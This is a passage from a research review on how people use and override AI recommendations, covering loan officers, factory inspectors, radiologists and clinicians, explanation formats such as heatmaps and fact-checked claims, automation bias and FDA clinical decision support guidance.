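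Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the model and having people re-examine those in which the borrower's characteristics form no consistent pattern. This differs from the common practice of sending people the cases where a model is least certain. A score close to the cut-off may come from a borrower who is average in every respect, and an officer has little to add to such a case.

### Choosing not to look

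In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) studied whether people want explanations of an AI's reasoning. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, using its predictions of default risk, and their decisions could determine who received real loans of $10,000. When an explanation revealed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

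Chan (2025) preregistered *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, in which participants considered two borrowers and could either approve only one, as the AI recommended, or override it and approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and tie bonuses to repayment for half of them. One explanation described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk. A second added a SHAP breakdown of the financial reasons for the higher-risk borrower's score, and a third added race and gender to the breakdown.

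Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance. A participant who suspects that the AI discriminates can follow it and collect the bonus without finding out whether it does. The avoidance faded when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender. Those changes made the explanations less threatening but not much quicker to read, which is a reason to doubt that participants skipped them mainly because reading them was tedious.

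If staff behave the same way, they will leave some of the most revealing explanations unopened when they have to request them. An employer might take the low usage to mean that staff trust the model or find explanations unhelpful. Showing explanations automatically would avoid this problem, but staff would override the model more often, at some cost to the lender. Whether that is better depends on more than profit, because US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a refused borrower who would have repaid misses out on a loan. But an override that grants a loan can hurt the borrower as well as the lender if the borrower defaults.

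Chan recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the experiment shows how online panel members behave in the role of loan officer. Professional loan officers may behave differently, but it isn't obvious how. They might be more inclined to avoid an explanation if knowing about discrimination would make them responsible for it, or more willing to look at one because an employer could ask them to justify refusing a loan.

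### What people would pay for an explanation

Participants also passed up useful explanations for reasons other than avoiding unwelcome news. In a second experiment, Chan had participants guess whether past borrowers had repaid their loans and measured how much they would pay to see why the AI had made its prediction. Some also had private information about the borrower. Participants undervalued the explanations, even when combining one with what they already knew would have made their guesses more accurate.

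For example, suppose an AI predicts that a borrower will default, but a participant privately knows that the borrower has just cleared a large debt. In half of these cases, the prediction rests mainly on the debt, and 80% of those borrowers repay. In the other half, it rests mainly on low income, and only 30% repay. Without an explanation, the participant does best by always guessing repayment, which is right 55% of the time. With an explanation, the participant can guess repayment when the reason was the debt and default when it was income, which is right 75% of the time. If each correct guess earns $1, the explanation is worth 20 cents per guess on average.

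To work this out, participants have to think through what they would do after each possible explanation. Chan found that people failed to reason this way. Someone who skips this step may feel that an explanation only repeats a prediction they already have.

The registered design included a test of that account, in which only half the participants would see a detailed illustration of how an explanation interacts with private information. If the illustration made people willing to pay more for explanations, training could do the same for staff. Either way, weak demand for explanations is poor evidence that they are useless, just as the intensive-care doctors' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to how those doctors used them.

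### A simpler score instead of an explanation

Some lenders may get more from changing how they present the score. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications, with a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. One group saw no AI score, and a second saw the exact score. The other three saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

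Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% made the most accurate decisions, 4 percentage points more accurate than specialists who saw the exact score and 6 points more accurate than those who saw no score. The simpler version was also about 7% faster to use.

People can decide better with less information, according to Dreyfuss and Hoong, because they often give a score too much or too little weight. A specialist might see a 60% chance of repayment, dislike something in the application, and deny a loan that the odds favour. If told only that the chance is above 50%, the same specialist might approve, because that range also includes applicants at 95% and so sounds more encouraging than 60%. The threshold also has to be in the right place. Correct approvals and correct denials earned equal bonuses, so a person relying only on the score should approve above 50%, and the 30%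 and 70% thresholds did less well.

The gain comes from making specialists follow the AI more closely. This was right in this experiment because the specialists' own judgement did not help predict repayment once the score was known. A simplified score would be riskier for an officer who has information that the model wasn't given. For example, an officer who has just heard that an applicant lost their job should probably deny the loan at a score of 55% but might still approve it at 95%, and can't distinguish the two cases if shown only "above 50%". Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the same threshold is approximately the best single cut-off even when people have private information, but the approximation is worse when many of them are close to changing their minds.

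The experiment had no group with explanations, so it cannot show whether adding them would work better or worse. It does show that a lender can improve decisions without them, but the benefit varied among staff. Men and women were about equally accurate without the AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it because they were more willing to rely on it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than experienced ones.

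### What officers know that the model doesn't

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that people increasingly have no systematic information advantage over AI in decisions like these, because models can use far more data than any one underwriter reads. If they are right, an officer can usually do no better than agree with the model. The microloan officers are a partial exception, since they corrected a model without necessarily having information the model lacked. But they needed an explanation to do it, and a more capable model might find the same connections itself, so private information is a more durable reason for overriding a model.

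*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 companies that sell goods on credit to other businesses. All used a credit-scoring platform whose neural network predicted late payment and recommended how much credit to give each customer. A randomly chosen half also got a slider for adjusting the recommendation and were told to use their expertise and private information. Companies could already depart from the recommendations, but those given the slider increased their departures by 18% more than those without it.

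Customers of the companies with the slider later paid more promptly and had better credit scores. The improvement appeared only among private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, the two groups did equally well. The model apparently had enough information about those customers that the suppliers had nothing useful to add.

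Suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks when competing for a customer, but they also received more orders afterwards. A supplier may knowingly accept a risky customer to win business, which would count as a mistake under a model trained only to predict late payment. So what counts as an improvement depends on what the operator is trying to achieve. The experiment was too short to show whether the extra sales were worth the risk in the long run. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

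### When officers add value and when they lose it

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender's small-business loans. The study was not randomised, but it gives more detail on why overrides succeed or fail. The lender's model draws on over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

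The company had let the model decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought officers back partly because a legal cap on interest rates no longer let it charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and the model was rejecting too many applicants for the business to grow. The new officers often overruled the model, which had recommended denying 61% of the loans they approved in 2024.

On average, officers earned the company less than the model's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the money lent, or about 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan. But they did better than the model in 52% of cases, and the results varied widely. The researchers looked for conditions associated with better or worse results, and measured each association as a share of the standard deviation (the typical spread) in officers' added profit.

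| Condition | Examples | Associated change in added profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer used soft information | Notes on suppliers, family support or the reason for a lawsuit | 3.2% to 12.7% higher |
| Conflicting interests | Personal ties to the borrower; pressure to meet a weekly target | 9.3% to 15.5% lower |
| Complicated application | Borrower has loans elsewhere; officer is new to the industry | 10.0% to 20.5% lower |
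| Tiredness | Peak hours; the half hour before dinner | 3.6% to 5.5% lower |

Soft information helped most when officers overrode a denial, which is when they most needed a reason the model lacked. For example, a lawsuit may count against a borrower in the data, but the borrower can explain in a meeting that a customer refused to pay and the case is nearly settled. Tiredness and complexity also did more harm when officers overrode the model than when they agreed with it.

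These findings are associations, and an officer who writes detailed notes about a borrower's suppliers may be more careful in other ways too. The comparison with the model is also partly hypothetical, because nobody knows what would have happened on the model's terms. If the company had denied a loan, it would have lent the money to somebody else, so the researchers had to assume what that money would have earned. They reached the same conclusions under two different assumptions. The data cover only approved loans, so they leave out any value officers added by rejecting applicants the model would have approved, and any harm officers did by rejecting good applicants.

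The finding on complicated applications and the microloan experiment involve different kinds of complexity, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The microloan officers added value only when they had more to read, but this included both extra data about each borrower and an explanation to help them use it. The small-business officers had harder cases, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether an explanation would have helped. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) supports the view that people struggle with hard cases. In its randomised experiment on car loans, algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting, but people performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans.

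In July 2024, the small-business lender began explicitly judging officers on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as how many they approved. After that, soft information became more valuable and personal ties did less harm, but tiredness and complexity did more harm. Chan's participants avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, so rewarding staff for repayment may encourage them to learn about the borrower but discourage them from learning about the model.

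A lender can also limit the damage from poor overrides by changing the default decision. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese company that lends against cars. The company first gave officers a credit score as advice, and later made the algorithm's decision the default, which officers could override. After the change, officers made only modest adjustments, and the gap in how much local and non-local borrowers could borrow against cars of the same value narrowed substantially. A strong default probably helps when officers' overrides reflect bias, but it may also discourage an officer who has useful private information from overriding it.

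Some banks may be moving away from loans that depend on such information. Spiegel (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, reports that heavier use of AI is associated with a falling share of small-business lending. This is only a correlation, but it would make sense if AI helps banks process credit scores and financial statements but doesn't help them judge a shop owner's reputation. Borrowers whose strengths don't appear in the data would then lose out before any officer could override a model for them.

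Chan's second experiment suggests that combining private information with an explanation would be valuable, but this remains untested on real loan officers because neither Costello and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues varied whether officers saw an explanation. An explanation could show an officer whether the score already reflects a lawsuit, and therefore whether what the borrower says about it is new information.

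*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered trial that could come closer to an answer. The planned sample is 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications at a bank. One hundred officers will work unaided, and 50 will use each of two versions of an AI assistant. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the final decision. If one version gives reasons and the other doesn't, the trial could isolate how explanations affect professionals making real loans. Its main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so it would still not show how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

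## Explanations that operators can check for themselves

An explanation may be most useful when operators can check it. The microloan officers could test a model's reasons against a long file, while Tapestry's allocators had little to test their stories against. If a model rejects a circuit board and marks a scratch on the photograph, an inspector can look at that spot and see whether the board is damaged. If the model instead lists the weights it gave to 50 measurements, the inspector has to take both the list and the recommendation on trust.

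### When checking pays

For an explanation to work this way, checking must take less effort than redoing the task and must show whether the recommendation is right.

Suppose an inspector has ten minutes to check 100 boards, and a model has misjudged 10 of them. A full inspection takes 30 seconds and is always right, so the inspector has time for 20, which will catch about 2 of the 10 errors. If marks on the photographs allow a 6-second check instead, the inspector can check every board. This will catch 8 errors if the quick check exposes 80% of them, but only 1 if it exposes 10%, in which case the inspector would do better to ignore the marks and fully inspect 20 boards.

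When time is short, a check that takes C seconds and exposes a share d of errors catches more than full inspections of R seconds if

C < d × R

In the example, both checks take 6 seconds, but the limit is 24 seconds for the useful one and 3 for the poor one. The formula ignores false alarms, so it overstates the value of a check that also leads the inspector to overturn correct recommendations.

A doctor in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) said that checking GPT-4's answers took more effort than making the diagnosis without it. This is one doctor's experience, but long, fluent answers can take a while to check.

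Feature attributions more often fail the other condition. A nurse who sees high blood lactate listed as the main reason for a sepsis alert can confirm that the lactate is high, which would catch a typing error. But the nurse can't confirm that the model gave lactate the right weight, and high lactate doesn't settle whether the patient has sepsis. Attributions can still help indirectly, as when contradictory reasons showed loan officers which cases to investigate.

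Forecasts are harder to check than descriptions. An operator can see whether a board is scratched, but a loan officer can't yet see whether a borrower will default and can check only the facts behind the forecast. Job counsellors and sales staff are in the same position.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for forecasts of this kind, in kidney disease and premature birth. Clinicians using pilot versions did not rely on abstract feature weights and wanted to check the model's logic against the patient's history. The tool therefore charts the patient's risk over time and lets clinicians open the measurements behind each risk factor. In a test with 16 clinicians, the senior ones examined the data more actively than the junior ones. The clinicians' confidence rose significantly, but their accuracy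 was about the same as at baseline. The sample is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but one would expect this result if clinicians could confirm the model's inputs and not its forecast.

### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

The best evidence that checkable explanations work comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). It reports two preregistered experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. In both, everyone saw the same AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap.

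The factory experiment took place at a Siemens site in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge photographs of 200 circuit boards, or about 10 seconds per board. Of these boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. The AI scored each board from 0 to 100, and workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. The heatmap highlighted places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers who took part, leaving out six who ran out of time and two who approved every product.

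In the medical experiment, 113 US radiologists reviewed 50 chest X-rays online, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. The score worked the same way, and the heatmap marked the regions that contributed most to it. The radiologists also had 35 minutes, or 42 seconds per image.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defective boards that people rejected and the share of faultless boards they approved, or the equivalents for X-rays. People can't score well on it just by approving everything.

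| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

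Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Neither group took longer to decide.

In the factory study, workers with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened from 80 to 95 percentage points. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, and 73% of the workers with heatmaps scored higher.

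Most of the gain came from workers overriding correct advice less often. The AI's published accuracy implies it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only the score wrongly overrode it on about 13 boards each, compared with about 3 for workers with heatmaps. Heatmaps helped workers catch only about half an additional AI error each, on average. A worker who sees a low score but can't find the defect may well approve the board, and the heatmap shows where to look.

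### Why radiologists gained less

The radiologists' results look more like compliance. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions they followed by 10 percentage points, but also raised the share of wrong predictions they followed by 7, so the gap between the two rates widened by only about 3 points. Balanced accuracy still rose because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays.

The share of all X-rays that radiologists judged correctly rose from about 71% to 79%, according to the formula for joint accuracy. If the AI had been right only half the time and radiologists had responded in the same way, the gain would have been about 1 point instead of 8. Under the same assumptions, the factory workers would have gained about 8 points, more than they gained with an AI that was nearly always right.

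The increase in following wrong predictions is uncertain, though. Senoner and colleagues report no statistical test for it. Each radiologist saw only five wrong predictions, so the 7-point difference amounts to one extra mistake for every three radiologists. They all saw the same five, so one unusually misleading heatmap could have produced the whole difference.

Heatmaps would have helped patients by reducing false alarms. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, but with them they flagged about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of about 14. The AI alone would have flagged only three healthy X-rays, but it would have missed two of the seven lesions, while radiologists with heatmaps missed fewer than one on average. Radiologists with heatmaps were therefore better than the AI alone only if missing a lesion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, which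 seems likely if a false alarm leads to a CT scan and the lesion might be cancer.

The difference between the two groups fits the idea that explanations help more when operators can verify them. According to Senoner and colleagues, factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could compare the highlighted spot with the same spot on the picture and see whether a component was missing. The heatmap reduces the effort of searching in both jobs, but a radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow on an X-ray still has to decide whether it is a lesion, and has no lesion-free picture of that patient's lungs to compare it with.

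Senoner and colleagues did not test this account, and it could also matter that the AI was more accurate on circuit boards and that the workers already knew the products. But expertise was probably not essential to the factory result. When online workers with no factory experience did the same task, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the professionals. The online workers apparently needed little training to see that a highlighted component was missing.

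A heatmap is also less likely to help when the AI has missed something. If the AI wrongly flags a healthy region, the radiologist can look there and disagree, but if it overlooks a lesion, the heatmap may highlight nothing useful or draw attention to the wrong part of the lung. Separate results for false alarms and misses would show how well heatmaps help with each, but each set of images had two misses and three false alarms, too few to draw firm conclusions about either.

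Both experiments used realistic mock tasks, so participants' decisions did not affect real products or patients. Defects and lesions appeared in 14% of images, more than these professionals would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably had little effect on the findings, because both groups saw the same images. That makes the comparison within each experiment fair, but the benefit could be larger or smaller in ordinary work. If only 1% of X-rays showed a lesion and the radiologists' error rates stayed the same, heatmaps would prevent about 93 false alarms per 1,000 patients, compared with 81 at the experiment's rate. But people who rarely find anything may stop looking carefully at the highlighted spots.

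### Splitting advice into claims

Heatmaps work for images, but language models give advice in prose. An answer about cancer treatment may contain a dozen statements about drugs, doses and timing, and a doctor checking them may have to search a guideline of several hundred pages. Atomic fact-checking is meant to make this easier by breaking the answer into short claims and linking each one to a passage in a source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that look up documents before answering.

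A randomised trial in 2026 tested this format with 356 clinicians, using oncology recommendations split into claims linked to treatment guidelines. The trial measured whether clinicians trusted the recommendations, not whether they made correct decisions. It can show whether linked claims make advice more convincing, but not whether they help clinicians reject bad advice. Even a large rise in trust could come from clinicians who checked the claims and found them sound, or from clinicians who saw the references and assumed someone else had checked the claims.

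A second trial, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), evaluated UroBot, a urology chatbot that puts references in its answers and shows previews of the source text. Judging by its title, this trial also aimed to increase trust. More trust isn't the same as calibrated trust, though it would be welcome if doctors were ignoring a reliable tool.

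Checking claims against a guideline can also miss some errors, depending on how the software splits the model's answer into claims. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for stage III disease in patients with normal kidney function, and a model recommends it for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the software shows the claim as "the guideline recommends this drug for stage III disease", the claim matches the linked passage, and a clinician who checks only that will find nothing wrong. If the claim includes "with normal kidney function", the clinician can compare it with the patient's blood tests in a few seconds.

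Omissions are even harder to catch. If the answer leaves out radiotherapy that the patient needs, every claim in it can be true, and there is no claim about radiotherapy to check. To notice the omission, the clinician has to know what the answer should have included, which is close to redoing the task.

Some claims also have no clear verdict. *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied medical claims from social media and found that they were hard to connect to clinical trial evidence and that judgements about them were partly subjective. Claims in an oncology recommendation should be easier to match to a guideline, because the model uses similar language. But two specialists may still disagree about whether a passage supports treating a particular patient.

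A better test of atomic fact-checking would give every clinician the same recommendations, some with planted errors, and show the linked claims to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. The errors should include claims that contradict their sources, claims that are true but don't apply to the patient, and missing treatments. Researchers could then see which errors clinicians caught and how long it took them. If the format works by letting clinicians check claims against their sources, it should help most with contradicted claims and least with missing treatments.

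NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received ChatGPT suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions in which researchers had planted serious mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial shows that doctors with some training can still miss mistakes in plausible text, but it did not test whether linked sources would have helped.

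### The FDA's condition

US law gives software makers a reason to let clinicians check recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that clinicians don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Hospitals can still use software that doesn't meet this criterion, but it falls under the FDA's device rules.

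The agency's current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways. It recommends that they give clinicians:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how it works, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
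- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The FDA also advises developers to start with the information that matters most for the decision, to avoid overloading clinicians. A developer could meet these recommendations without feature attributions by showing how a patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A clinician can check that match more easily than a list of weights.

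Operators can review the basis for a recommendation without being able to verify the recommendation itself. A doctor who reads that researchers validated a model on 40,000 patients still doesn't know whether the model is right about the patient in the room. The information helps most when it reveals a mismatch, for example if the model's developers had no data on pregnant women and the patient is pregnant.

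Clinicians may miss such a mismatch unless somebody points it out. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), physicians considered evidence from a randomised trial and from a machine-learning model. When the two conflicted, a substantial proportion switched to the treatment supported by the model. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to prefer the trial's treatment when told that the model had not been trained on patients like theirs. They may have been trying to give the interviewer a sensible answer, but the result suggests that a short warning on the screen could be more useful than a full description of the data in the manual.

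Another of the exemption's four criteria excludes software that analyses medical images, which is the kind with the best evidence for checkable explanations. An X-ray tool like the one in Senoner and colleagues' experiment would therefore still count as a device, however good its heatmap was.

### Review under time pressure

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review its recommendations. For example, software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts can avoid device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis or stroke also counts as a device.

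Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that this rests on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. They say the bias increases in urgent situations because people can't adequately consider other information. The claim is plausible, but the law firm Cooley points out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA supports its concern with a single source from 2004. Cooley also notes that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their work. The National Law Review similarly warns that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings.

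Senoner and colleagues' results suggest that operators' ability to catch an AI's errors depends on whether a conclusive check exists and how long it takes compared with the time available. Factory workers with heatmaps used 5 of their roughly 10 seconds per board and overrode 97% of the AI's wrong predictions. Radiologists used about 10 of their 42 seconds per X-ray and overrode only half. More time would probably not have helped the radiologists much, since they left most of it unused.

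By that standard, the FDA's line is reasonable for most emergencies. A doctor facing a sepsis alert can't confirm the diagnosis quickly, and waiting for test results may harm the patient. Device regulation at least makes the developer answer to a regulator, which matters more when the clinician can't check the advice. But some urgent recommendations are easy to check. If an alert warns that a patient is allergic to a drug the doctor has just ordered, the doctor can confirm the allergy in the record within seconds.

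The line is less convincing for decisions that are not urgent. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software recommends treatments for kidney failure, and the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the recommendation. A doctor with 15 minutes per patient may not have time to read them, or any reason to suspect that the software is wrong about this patient. Flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered the physicians' scores even though they were working on written cases, not in an emergency.

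Neither of Senoner and colleagues' experiments varied the time limit, so they can't show how quickly a heatmap's benefit disappears as people hurry. A direct test would randomise both the explanation and the time available, and count how many planted errors clinicians caught in each condition. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the criterion. Tests that measured only whether clinicians understood the explanation would not show whether anyone used it to catch a mistake.

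## Explanations that persuade clinicians when the model is wrong

Being able to check an explanation doesn't help people who find it convincing and never check it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affected 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the study in August 2026. When the model was wrong, lay people who read a written explanation did worse than those who saw only the prediction. Physicians' accuracy barely changed, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

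### The skin diagnosis study

Lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Physicians had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, knowing nothing else about the patient. Everyone judged each photograph twice, once with the model's prediction and once without it. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of 12 for lay people and on about 79% for physicians.

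All participants saw the model's prediction and confidence. About three-quarters, chosen at random, also saw an explanation: a heatmap, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with deciding unaided.

| What lay people saw | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
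|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each kind of explanation increased both the gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones, as would be expected if people were following the model. Compared with the prediction alone, the written rationale added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a less accurate model, the rationale would do more harm than good once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

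The differences in overall accuracy between the four formats were not statistically significant. There is somewhat stronger evidence that wrong predictions did more harm when they came with written rationales than when they were shown alone (p = 0.035).

Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanoma, so the overall gain of 6 points implies a rise of only about 1 point on the cancers. A tool like this might spare people some unnecessary appointments, but these results give little reason to expect it to find many cancers they would otherwise miss.

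### How well physicians resisted bad advice

Physicians' first diagnosis was right for 11.5% of photographs without the model and about 33% with it. The prediction alone helped them most and the written rationale least. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

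When the model was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the lead author, who suggests that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

That may be true, but accuracy that starts at 11.5% can't fall far. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, reads a persuasive rationale for Lyme disease, and switches. If the patient actually has pityriasis rosea, the physician was wrong both before and after, so accuracy doesn't change even though the explanation misled the physician. To show this effect, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

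They also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that a larger proportion of the students were "deferential". They classed a participant as deferential if that person was right only on photographs where the model was right. A student who ignored the model and misdiagnosed the photographs it got wrong would also meet that definition, so the comparison partly measures skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with.

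Physicians also made limited use of good advice. Even with the model's help, they were right far less often than it was. But they included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions about 60% of the time, up from 16% unaided. Many apparently treated the model's answer as a possibility to consider, which could still help a patient if it led the doctor to order the right test.

Written rationales appeared to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without any AI, and the benefit persisted when the model was wrong. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can refer the patient to a specialist. But the study had only about 19 physicians in each of its eight conditions, 153 in total, so this result needs repeating. Among lay people, rationales for wrong predictions made confidence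 a worse guide to accuracy.

### Changing when people see the advice

Half of the eight conditions asked for a diagnosis before showing the model's prediction, and the other half showed the prediction first. Seeing the prediction first raised the proportion of deferential lay people by about 8 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. The largest rise among physicians, 19 percentage points, was in the group with written rationales. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

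The preprint reports that showing the prediction first led to worse outcomes when the model was wrong. The published abstract, listed on Stanford's *All Publications* page, says only that doing so "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, given how the researchers defined deference. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first takes time, but it is still a reasonable precaution, and it gives a hospital a record of what they thought before the advice.

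For lay people, the plain prediction did the least harm when the model was wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest showing similar images instead of a written story, but in their data similar images made wrong predictions slightly more harmful than no explanation did. They also recommend making the model's uncertainty clearer in each case, but the only way of doing this that they tested was displaying its confidence.

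Another option is to hide advice that is likely to do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians chose treatments for simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. When the system withheld predictions likely to do harm and notified clinicians, wrong advice did less damage, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition the patient had. The researchers also assumed that the harmful predictions could already be identified, which a real hospital could do only imperfectly.

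### Heatmaps that revealed a bias

Explanations might be expected to help most when a model makes systematic errors, because a clinician who sees that the model relies on something irrelevant can discount its advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023).

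The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

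Unaided accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did expose the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density when the question was about the heart and lungs. But clinicians who saw them recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, or they may have reversed more than half of the loss. The best estimate is about a fifth, which is too little to rely on as a safeguard.

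To recognise the error from the highlighted area, a clinician has to notice that the area is bone, recall that pneumonia doesn't show up there, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model is treating age as evidence of pneumonia. A clinician could easily stop after the first step and assume that the model has detected something subtle. The experiment did not include a written explanation that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age, which would have required much less inference.

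Clinicians may also sense that advice is odd without consulting the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians. The physicians looked significantly more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. By contrast, the cards in Han and colleagues' X-ray experiment prompted people to look again at the image.

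### Clinicians respond in different ways

An average can also hide opposite effects on different clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues at Oxford asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally take measurements and compare them with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages: first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar-looking parts of the model's training images.

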